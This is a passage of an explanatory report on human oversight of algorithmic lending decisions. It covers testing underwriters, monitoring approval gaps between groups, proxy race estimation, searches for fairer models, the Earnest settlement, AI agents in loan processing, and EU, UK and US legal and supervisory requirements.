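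The lender sets a pass mark beforehand. In each group, underwriters must overturn at least 70% of wrongful refusals (the hit rate) and no more than 10% of sound ones (the false-alarm rate), and the groups' hit rates must be within 10 percentage points of each other.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals overturned | 78 of 100 (78%) | 62 of 100 (62%) | 70% |
| Sound refusals overturned | 16 of 200 (8%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 8.5% |

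The combined figures meet the first two requirements, but the desk fails because its underwriters miss too many errors in group B. The 16-point difference in hit rates is about two and a half times its standard error. A team with a true hit rate of exactly 70% would fall short of the pass mark by chance about half the time. To be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is above 70%, the lender would need to see about 78 hits out of 100. If a few underwriters account for most of the misses, the lender would need more underwriters as well as more files in the test.

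A third of these test files contain wrongful refusals, compared with 2% in the earlier example of ordinary work, so underwriters who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. Mixing the files into their normal queue over several months would give a more realistic result. At the 2% rate, the same underwriters would correct 14 of the 20 wrongful refusals in every 1,000 but also overturn about 83 sound ones. The lender has to decide whether this balance is acceptable before it sets the pass mark.

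The lender could also use the test to compare aids, for example by randomly assigning some underwriters to judge files before seeing the score. It should repeat the test when the model changes, because the new version may make different mistakes.

Each error in this test is visible in a single file, so underwriters could find them all while the weight on postcodes continued to lower group B's approval rate.

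## Monitoring outcomes across all decisions and stopping a model

A lender can detect the effect of a postcode by comparing results across thousands of applications. In this form of oversight, called human-on-the-loop, an analyst counts approvals in each group, tests whether a gap could be due to chance and looks for its cause. Someone with enough authority then changes the model or stops it.

Underwriters cannot detect unequal approval rates from the refusals they review. Suppose an underwriter at the hypothetical lender reads 50 refusals a month. About 13 will come from group B, which accounts for 1,160 of the lender's 4,360 refusals. If the model approved both groups at the same rate, the figure would be about 10. But the underwriter never sees the approved applications, so they cannot calculate either group's approval rate or know to expect 10.

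Even an analyst who sees every decision needs enough of them. To detect a gap between two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, the lender needs about this many applicants from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would show a gap 5% of the time if none existed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real gap of that size 80% of the time. Detecting a gap between 60% and 42% takes about 120 applicants per group, and detecting one between 60% and 55% takes about 1,530.

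Groups are rarely the same size. If four-fifths of applicants belong to group A, the lender needs about 370 applications in total to detect the larger gap and 4,800 to detect the smaller one. At 10,000 applications a year, that takes about two weeks for the larger gap and six months for the smaller.

### Estimating which group applicants belong to

US mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but other lenders generally may not ask for it, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The CFPB's solution was to estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For someone with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

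P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)·P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s)·P(g | r′),

where the sum covers all the groups. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in that area. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of all group B's members and 0.005% of group A's. The probability that she belongs to group B is then 0.4 × 0.0002 / (0.4 × 0.0002 + 0.6 × 0.00005), or 73%.

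Elliott, one of the method's creators, has said it was designed to compare large groups, not to guess one person's race, Auto Finance News reported. The method works poorly for Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans, largely because of slavery. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compared its guesses with the race that borrowers had stated on pandemic loans to small businesses. The method's errors about who was Black outnumbered its correct identifications by more than two to one.

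Errors in estimating race hid much of the gap in approvals. Greenwald and colleagues studied an online loan marketplace and found that lenders approved Black applicants 1.3 percentage points less often than others when the researchers estimated race from names and addresses. The gap was 2.3 points when they used applicants' LinkedIn photographs, which had matched borrowers' own answers much better. Lenders may have learned to approve people whose names and addresses suggest they are Black, which would narrow the measured gap more than the real one. But random errors in the estimates would also narrow the measured gap.

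*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains why. Each estimated group includes people from other groups, so its average mixes their outcomes. Suppose the invented lender labels 600 of group B's 2,000 applicants as A and 600 of group A's 8,000 as B. Its labels are 88% accurate, but the measured approval rates become 58.7% for A and 47.4% for B. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths benchmark.

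This assumes that the mislabelled people are typical of their groups, but often they are not. Members of group A who live in poor districts are more likely to get the label B and may also have lower scores. If the model approves 40% of the mislabelled members of group A and 55% of those in group B, the measured ratio is 0.61, which exaggerates the gap. Xin and colleagues found distortions in both directions when they linked North Carolina voters' stated race to car insurance prices.

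Analysts can correct some of this by using the probabilities without assigning anyone to a group. Suppose the lender approves 58.2% of applicants with a 10% chance of belonging to group B, and 45.6% of those with an 80% chance. A straight line through these points reaches 60% at a probability of zero and 42% at a probability of one, which are the two groups' true approval rates. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) tested a version of this method on partly simulated data from Los Angeles mortgages. Its typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for a common method that counts each applicant fractionally in every group.

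The correction works only if the probabilities are accurate and if names and addresses do not affect approval among people of the same race. A model that penalizes postcodes violates the second condition. Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames alone then, although the results are less precise. The method in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) allows location to affect the decision, as long as surnames have no separate effect.

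### Measuring errors as well as approvals

An approval ratio does not show whether the model misjudges anyone's risk, so the lender also needs repayment data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans that a US online platform had made in 2019 with no human involvement. The paper argues that if the platform had priced risk accurately, it would have earned similar returns from every group. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

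The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built their own model from the same inputs. They traced the differences partly to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Women therefore paid more than their risk justified. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors, but Coots and colleagues note that doing so would violate US fair-lending law. It would presumably also have raised prices for Black borrowers.

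Comparing default rates would have been less informative. If a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, most of one group's borrowers might have a risk of 2% and most of another's a risk of 8%. Their default rates would then differ even if the model estimated every risk correctly. Comparing returns avoids much of this problem, but it covers only people who got loans. To find out whether the model wrongly refuses one group more often, a lender could approve a small random sample of applicants whose estimated risk is just above the 10% cutoff and record how many repay.

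### Setting alert levels

Monthly figures vary a lot by chance. The invented lender receives about 167 applications a month from group B. If its true ratio were 0.80, the monthly figure would usually be between 0.67 and 0.95, while a twelve-month figure would usually be between 0.76 and 0.84. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the lender tests for a gap every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a higher chance if it tests several groups.

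The lender could therefore set two alert levels. A twelve-month ratio below 0.85 might trigger an investigation, and one below 0.75 might pause automatic refusals unless the analyst can explain it within ten working days. A monthly drop too large to be chance would also trigger an investigation. Agreeing on these levels in advance makes it harder for a manager to dismiss a ratio of 0.74 as close enough.

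FinRegLab's April 2026 framework describes similar plans for monitoring a model's general performance. The plans specify what to measure and what to do if performance, the data or the distribution of scores changes substantially. Staff independent of the developers review the plans. Banks also watch for shifts in the model's inputs and in the reasons for refusals. When a model has hundreds of inputs, some banks focus more on the most predictive ones, so that staff don't spend time on changes that hardly affect scores.

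The framework leaves out fair-lending compliance because federal regulators were revising the rules. A lender that followed it could therefore detect a loss of accuracy but miss a widening gap between groups. To catch that gap, the lender would have to add the approval ratio and the error rates to its monitoring plan.

### From an alert to a decision

After an alert, the analyst checks each stage of the process to find where the gap appeared or widened. Perhaps fewer people in group B completed their applications, or underwriters reversed more of the group's approvals. If the gap is already in the scores, the analyst can rescore past applications without the postcode deduction. The problem may also have started at the same time as a new model version, a new data source or a change in the cutoff.

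Changing the cutoff is the quickest remedy, but it affects every applicant. With the score distribution used earlier and no overrides, the invented lender would get these results.

| Cutoff | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 47.5% | 32% | 0.67 |
| 600 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| 580 | 80% | 62% | 0.78 |

Lowering the cutoff to 580 would add 2,000 riskier loans and still leave the ratio below 0.80. A lower cutoff for group B alone would be disparate treatment. If the postcode is the cause, the lender has to replace the model and may need to pause the old one until the replacement is ready.

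The lender should decide in advance who can take each step.

| Action | Who might hold the power | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cutoff | Credit committee | A forecast of the additional defaults |
| Replace the model | Head of modelling, after an independent check | A tested alternative |
| Pause the model | Risk manager | A fallback process |
| Compensate applicants | Senior management | Records that show whom the fault harmed |

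In practice, the people who find the problem often lack these powers. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, June 2026), a study led partly by the nonprofit Upturn, draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US finance. Participants said the business side decides whether to use a model that produces a disparity. One engineer described the fair-lending team as a legal adviser whose advice an executive may ignore.

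A risk manager can pause a model in practice only if they don't first have to persuade the executive whose sales depend on it. The switch that turns the model off also has to work, and the lender needs a plan for handling applications while it is off. Without that plan, pausing the model means stopping lending, and managers will avoid doing it.

At a small lender, underwriters could take over from the model. At half an hour per application, 10,000 applications a year come to 20 hours of work per working day, which three people could handle. A lender with a million applications would need nearly 300 people, so it would have to fall back on an earlier model or a simpler scorecard, after checking that the replacement does not penalize the same postcodes. FinRegLab warns that updates to the surrounding software can change a model's outputs, so keeping a copy of an old model may not be enough.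 The lender should run the fallback from time to time to check that it still works.

A partial pause is often easier. The lender could let the model keep approving applicants and send only the refusals to underwriters, who would need to follow written rules to avoid introducing new disparities. The lender should also decide who can end the pause and what evidence they need. Otherwise it may restore the old model as soon as the review queue gets long.

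Pausing the model does not help people the lender has already refused. If the lender has kept each applicant's data and score, it can recalculate the scores without the postcode and offer loans or payments to those who would have passed.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can look for a less discriminatory alternative before a problem appears, because developers can often build several models that predict default about equally well but approve different people. The lender trains a range of models with different inputs and settings, measures each one's accuracy and approval ratio on data it did not use for training, chooses one and records why it rejected the others.

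The choice depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three thresholds used in practice. The alternative may have to come within one or two percentage points of the current model, fall within that model's margin of error, or outperform an earlier version the lender used. Suppose the invented lender's current model has an AUC of 0.780, with a margin of error of 0.006, and the previous version scored 0.750.

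| Model | AUC | Ratio | Acceptable if it must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 0.70 | – |
| Without postcode | 0.777 | 0.75 | Fall within the margin of error |
| Different inputs and settings | 0.768 | 0.81 | Come within two points |
| Few inputs | 0.755 | 0.86 | Beat the previous version |

A lender that tolerates no loss of accuracy would keep the current model. The margin-of-error rule allows only the model without the postcode, and the most generous rule allows all three alternatives. *Algorithmic UDAP* also discusses whether to require a fixed reduction in disparity, such as two points, for each point of lost accuracy.

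If developers try thousands of models, the one with the best ratio may have come out ahead partly by chance, so they should test it again on fresh data.

### How US lenders did this

In interviews by Black and colleagues, everyone who worked at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a team responsible for compliance. These institutions usually checked first for inputs that were protected characteristics or close proxies for them. Some kept green, yellow and red lists of permitted, doubtful and forbidden inputs. The institutions then tested their riskiest models, such as those for underwriting and pricing, for disparate impact, typically using BISG, which estimates race from surname and address.

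The institutions' standards varied widely. One compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the existing differences between groups. A lawyer at another said it often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because staff were unsure what they would change in response to the results. Testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics.

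Most participants who described a search for alternatives relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which developers remove one input at a time and retrain the model. This can work if a single input causes the gap, but in a complicated model, other inputs may carry the same information. Several participants thought the method was outdated. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. One engineer's firm used adversarial debiasing, the method Alcarva tested, and found it far more effective than dropping inputs.

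Many firms accepted almost no loss of accuracy to reduce disparities. A vendor said modellers would treat a difference of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same firms might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss for this purpose.

Firms also separated model developers from testers so that nobody could put race into a model. At some firms, developers could not see the test results either. An engineer said they "would just be told to change the model" without knowing how. One institution let developers check for bias with an automatic tool but limited the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times might in effect work out the demographic data.

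Participants said regular examinations by regulators motivated this work more than lawsuits did. A lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." The study did not include smaller institutions. The interviews took place before federal regulators withdrew much of that pressure, so current practice may be weaker.

### The legal risk of measuring

Some lenders worry that measuring disparities will expose them to legal risk. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against it. Many in the industry also believe that using demographic data to develop a model is disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to reduce a disparity. Lenders also have less incentive to test since a federal rule removed disparate impact from the main credit-discrimination regulation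 in July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

But a lender can measure results by group without giving information about race to any model. An engineer in the Upturn study said the firm's lawyers accepted a search for models that used demographic data only to compare the finished versions. In this search, the engineer said, developers varied the inputs and settings. Black and colleagues reject the view that more direct methods of reducing bias are necessarily disparate treatment, but do not argue the point in their paper.

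If a lender doesn't measure a disparity, a state attorney general or a plaintiff's expert can often calculate it later from the lender's own records. The lender will then have no evidence that it looked for a better model. In a Massachusetts case, the failure to test was itself an allegation.

### Earnest Operations

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains allegations about both the company's models and its underwriters. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

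Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college, so a reliable borrower could lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that using this rate penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

Human review at Earnest also had problems. Company policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override both decisions and prices. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no procedure for recording these exceptions, and underwriters discussed one another's biases in internal messages.

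The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If so, removing the underwriters' discretion would not have removed its effects, because the new model had learned from their choices. The state further alleged that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems.

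The settlement requires Earnest to run fair-lending tests every year on its underwriting models and on the rules that reject applicants automatically, and to assess human decisions every year. A model update or a credible complaint from an employee, for example, can trigger extra tests. An internal oversight team must keep an inventory of the models, and staff must be able to report concerns to the team without repercussions. Earnest must keep records of each decision for four years, and its data must include the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction and whether the borrower repaid. An analyst could use such records to tell whether bias came from the model or from staff overrides.

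The settlement does not set a ratio at which Earnest must stop a model. It also lets the attorney general decide how to use the $2.5 million, including whether it goes to the affected applicants.

### When AI agents handle several steps

An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. In lending, it might ask for missing documents, work out an applicant's income from bank statements, obtain a score, draft the decision and send it. A lender that monitored only the scores would miss disparities in the other steps. The agent might ask one group for more documents or misread the irregular income of self-employed people. Some applicants would give up before they had a score.

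Small differences between groups compound across steps, as they do in appeals. If an application has to pass five steps, and group B's success rate at each is 96% of group A's, group B's overall success rate is about 82% of group A's, though no single step would look alarming. The lender therefore needs to record how many people in each group enter and leave every step, how long they wait and what the agent asks them for.

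An agent can also change more often than a credit scoring model. The lender might edit its instructions, or a vendor might update the language model behind it, and either change could affect how it treats applicants. FinRegLab notes that vendors differ widely in how much they disclose about their models, while banks remain responsible for complying with the law. A lender should log which version handled each application, require vendors to give notice of updates, and repeat its tests after an update.

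Stopping an agent takes more than switching off the score, because the agent may already have drafted refusals, requested documents and scheduled messages for hundreds of people. The risk manager needs to be able to withdraw the agent's permission to send decisions, hold anything in the queue and see how far each application has got. Staff can then continue from the last step they trust, without asking every applicant to start again.

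## What the law requires of human review

Applicants turned down by an automated decision can ask for a person to review it under EU and UK law and, from January 2027, under Colorado law. US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but not to have a person reconsider it. Other rules govern how firms supervise their models, whether or not an applicant complains.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

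Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A firm may fully automate a decision about a person in only three cases: when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It can therefore automate every refusal and provide a reviewer only for applicants who ask.

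The protection would be weak if credit bureaus could avoid it by saying that they only calculate scores, and lenders could avoid it by saying that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

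The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. An underwriter's signature on the refusal may therefore not be enough to take the process outside Article 22. The ruling sets no percentage for "draws strongly". A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with failing scores probably meets the test, but one that refuses 60 and can document other reasons has a better argument that it does not.

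In February 2025, the court ruled on how much a firm must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

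Such an explanation could reveal that an applicant fell below the cutoff because of her address, which reviewers often miss. The invented lender's applicant with a score of 592 lost 15 points for her postcode. Without that deduction she would have scored 607 and passed the cutoff of 600. The explanation would not tell her whether repayment data justified the deduction.

A newer law, the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, gives borrowers a broader right to review. It set 20 November 2026 as its start date and generally covers loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Borrowers can request human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, even if an underwriter also took part. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision.

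### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR through token review, such as having someone routinely apply the model's output without influencing the result.

Each part of the test rules out a different kind of review. Some advisers at Poland's employment service lacked authority because their managers prohibited them from changing the software's categories. A new employee who doesn't know what the score measures lacks competence. Someone who spends 1.2 seconds on a file, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, can't have considered the relevant data.

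In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court found that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. A lender in the same position would need records of what its reviewers read and how they reached their decisions, not just a policy describing their powers.

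The guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling set somewhat different tests. An underwriter may have full authority, read every document and still agree with an accurate score 98% of the time. That would probably count as meaningful involvement under the guidelines, but a court applying SCHUFA might still find that the lender drew strongly on the score. The lender could respond with test results showing that its underwriters overturn refusals when the file contains an error.

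### The UK and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, allows firms to automate most decisions with significant effects, even when none of the three EU exceptions applies. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

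A UK lender must tell people about automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Applicants therefore keep the right to a review afterwards, but they lose most of the protection against being subject to automated decisions at all.

The act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, a firm must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so an underwriter's review may not count as meaningful if it adds little to the score. Ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not count.

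Colorado's SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's 2024 AI law would have required firms to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and this would have led them to look for disparities across all their decisions. The new act drops that duty but keeps a right to human review after an adverse decision, which applies to one file at a time.

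The 2024 law treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their regulators examined them under substantially equivalent rules on AI, and it had a separate provision for insurers. A financial firm has to check the new act's exemptions before assuming the same treatment still applies.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on firms even if no applicant complains. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes fraud detection, and the insurance category excludes car and home insurance. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them until 2 December 2027.

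The act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to do the following.

| Ability required by Article 14 | Example at a loan desk |
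|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | The underwriter knows that the model reads income only from a salary field |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training shows underwriters how easily people follow a wrong score |
| Interpret the output correctly | The underwriter knows what chance of default a score of 592 represents |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The software lets the underwriter approve a failing score |
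| Interrupt the system | A risk manager can halt automatic refusals |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve every loan decision. A lender could therefore argue that, for routine cases, it is enough to have a risk manager who monitors the system and can intervene. The act requires two people to verify a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces.

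Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents certain serious risks and keep its logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

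Other articles require a lender or insurer, before using a high-risk credit or insurance system, to assess its effects on fundamental rights, describe the human oversight and notify the regulator of the results. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the act gives no specific guidance on what kind or degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable. A lender could therefore meet the oversight requirements and still not know whether an adverse impact ratio of 0.70 is lawful.

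### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Article 14 names only one cognitive bias, automation bias. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. A European Parliament opinion had referred to experiments on the problem and called for safe design and appropriate training, but the final act's preamble omits that explanation.

The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the firm using the system. Suppose a software company puts a clear warning beside every score, and a bank gives each underwriter forty files to finish by five o'clock. The company can cite its warning as evidence that it met its duty. The bank must provide "support" under Article 26, but that article does not mention automation bias or limit workloads. Psychological research finds that design, individual motivation, and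 working conditions all contribute to the bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the act's division of responsibility does not match the causes.

A provider might also fulfil the awareness duty without changing what any reviewer does, since research on cockpits and control rooms found that instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the act should regulate the risk of bias directly. They propose that the EU's harmonized standards, the technical specifications that help firms comply with the act, refer to current research on automation bias and human-AI interaction.

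Enforcement would require evidence that a reviewer relied too much on the AI's output. Laux and Ruschemeier think this is hard to prove because it is often unclear what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In their example, job interviews fail the four-fifths test but may still be fair.

A lender's experiment could show that recommendations influence reviewers, but this might not help an individual applicant prove that a recommendation led to their refusal. Suppose underwriters read similar borderline files, with a recommendation to refuse attached to a random half. They refuse 30% of the files without a recommendation and 45% of those with one. If the recommendation never led anyone to approve a loan, about 30 of every 45 applicants refused after a recommendation would have been refused anyway, so each of the 45 has about a one-in-three chance of having lost the loan because of it. A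 civil court in England or the United States would usually require an applicant to show that this was more likely than not.

The model may have detected real risk that underwriters missed, so the 15-point increase does not prove overreliance. To prove it, the lender would need to test underwriters on files where the right answer is known. A regulator could ask for such tests without identifying which applicants automation bias had harmed.

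### Federal credit discrimination law in the United States

The official interpretations of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, cover a "gray band" of scores, equivalent to a referral band, in which an application is neither approved nor refused on its score alone. If an underwriter then refuses the application, the lender's stated reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment.

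In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, which the regulation had recognized since 1977, a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that under the new rule, in force since 21 July, neutral criteria violate the regulation only if someone designs or applies them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

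The invented lender's postcode deduction would therefore be lawful under the new Regulation B if the lender had kept it only to predict defaults, but unlawful if a manager had kept it to exclude group B. A reviewer reading the applicant's file would see the same 15-point deduction in both cases.

The change also alters the legal risk of using reviewers. A lender can still face a disparate treatment claim if its underwriters treat similar applicants differently because of race, but Regulation B no longer exposes it to a claim if its model unintentionally produces a wide gap between groups. A lender worried only about this regulation might decide that removing its reviewers is safest. That would prevent biased overrides but leave the model's errors in place.

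The rule also limits how for-profit lenders can openly narrow a gap through special credit programmes for groups that have difficulty getting loans. These lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The requirements for nonprofit programmes, refusal notices and record-keeping are unchanged.

### The challenges to the CFPB's rule

The CFPB (2026) presented its amendments as clarifying the obligations Congress had imposed. It reads the act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two fair-lending consultancies sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026 to have the rule set aside.

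Their case depends partly on the words "on the basis of". The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Congress modelled the act on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that recognized disparate impact in employment. It adds that Congress did not pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The bureau answers that the text is clear enough to interpret without considering the act's wider purpose.

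The plaintiffs also have a commercial interest, since the two consultancies test lenders' models and report losing work because of the rule. That loss is some evidence that lenders are doing less testing.

Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule stays in force while the case continues. Written arguments are due to end on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the bureau, because the act lacks the language that typically supports disparate-impact claims. However, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge could decide that the act still allows such claims.

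A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations also object to narrower rules on discouraging people from applying. These rules, in Regulation B, used to cover acts, such as sending people of color to a different office, as well as statements. They now cover only statements and images. Such acts can keep people from applying, and people who never apply are neither seen by a reviewer nor counted in an approval ratio.

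### What other US laws still cover

Lenders can still face claims of disparate impact under other laws. Which ones apply depends on the loan.

| Type of loan | Regulation B | Fair Housing Act | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, home equity or home improvement | Intentional discrimination only | Disparate impact too | Varies by state |
| Car loan, credit card or other personal loan | Intentional discrimination only | Does not apply | Varies by state |

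The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It also required a strong causal connection between the policy and the disparity, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. A plaintiff could not rely on a ratio of 0.70 alone but would have to trace the gap to a policy such as the postcode deduction.

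In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed removing all of its disparate-impact regulations. This would eliminate the detailed framework for deciding disparate-impact cases, but people could still bring them because that right comes from the statute. The statute would cover the home improvement loans in the Deposit Guaranty case but not the invented lender's ordinary personal loans.

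State law matters most for those other loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and Maryland strengthened its fair-housing law in May 2026. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance that existing civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A national lender may therefore need to keep measuring disparities and searching for less discriminatory models, even though Regulation B no longer gives it a reason to.

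### What US bank supervisors expect

US bank supervisors have long expected banks to check their models, but their current guidance leaves much of the human role unspecified. From 2011, the main document was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on model risk that the OCC also adopted. It called for "effective challenge", which meant critical review by informed people who were independent of the model's developers and able to get the model changed.

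SR 26-2 replaced that letter in 2026. An opinion piece in American Banker welcomed the end of the old framework, which was built for predictable statistical models and had caused uncertainty when banks applied it rigidly to large language models. But the piece objected that the new guidance excludes large language models without stating what supervisors expect instead. A bank could therefore have clear guidance for its credit-scoring model but little for the language model that summarizes the applicant's file.

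In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after a September executive order's term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency used AI to help prepare the framework.

Under the framework, a bank may have people in the loop or on the loop. It may decide how much to involve them based on the possible consequences, how independently the system acts, how many actions it takes and how easily someone can reverse them. The bank may also document when a person must review or suspend the system, and test how the bank would operate without it.

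None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Examiners may still ask about the topics it covers. In June, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination and ask how banks organize human review and emergency shutdowns. The agencies had so far treated these discussions mainly as fact-finding.

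Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, criticized the framework for leaving banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it cannot explain a refusal. The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

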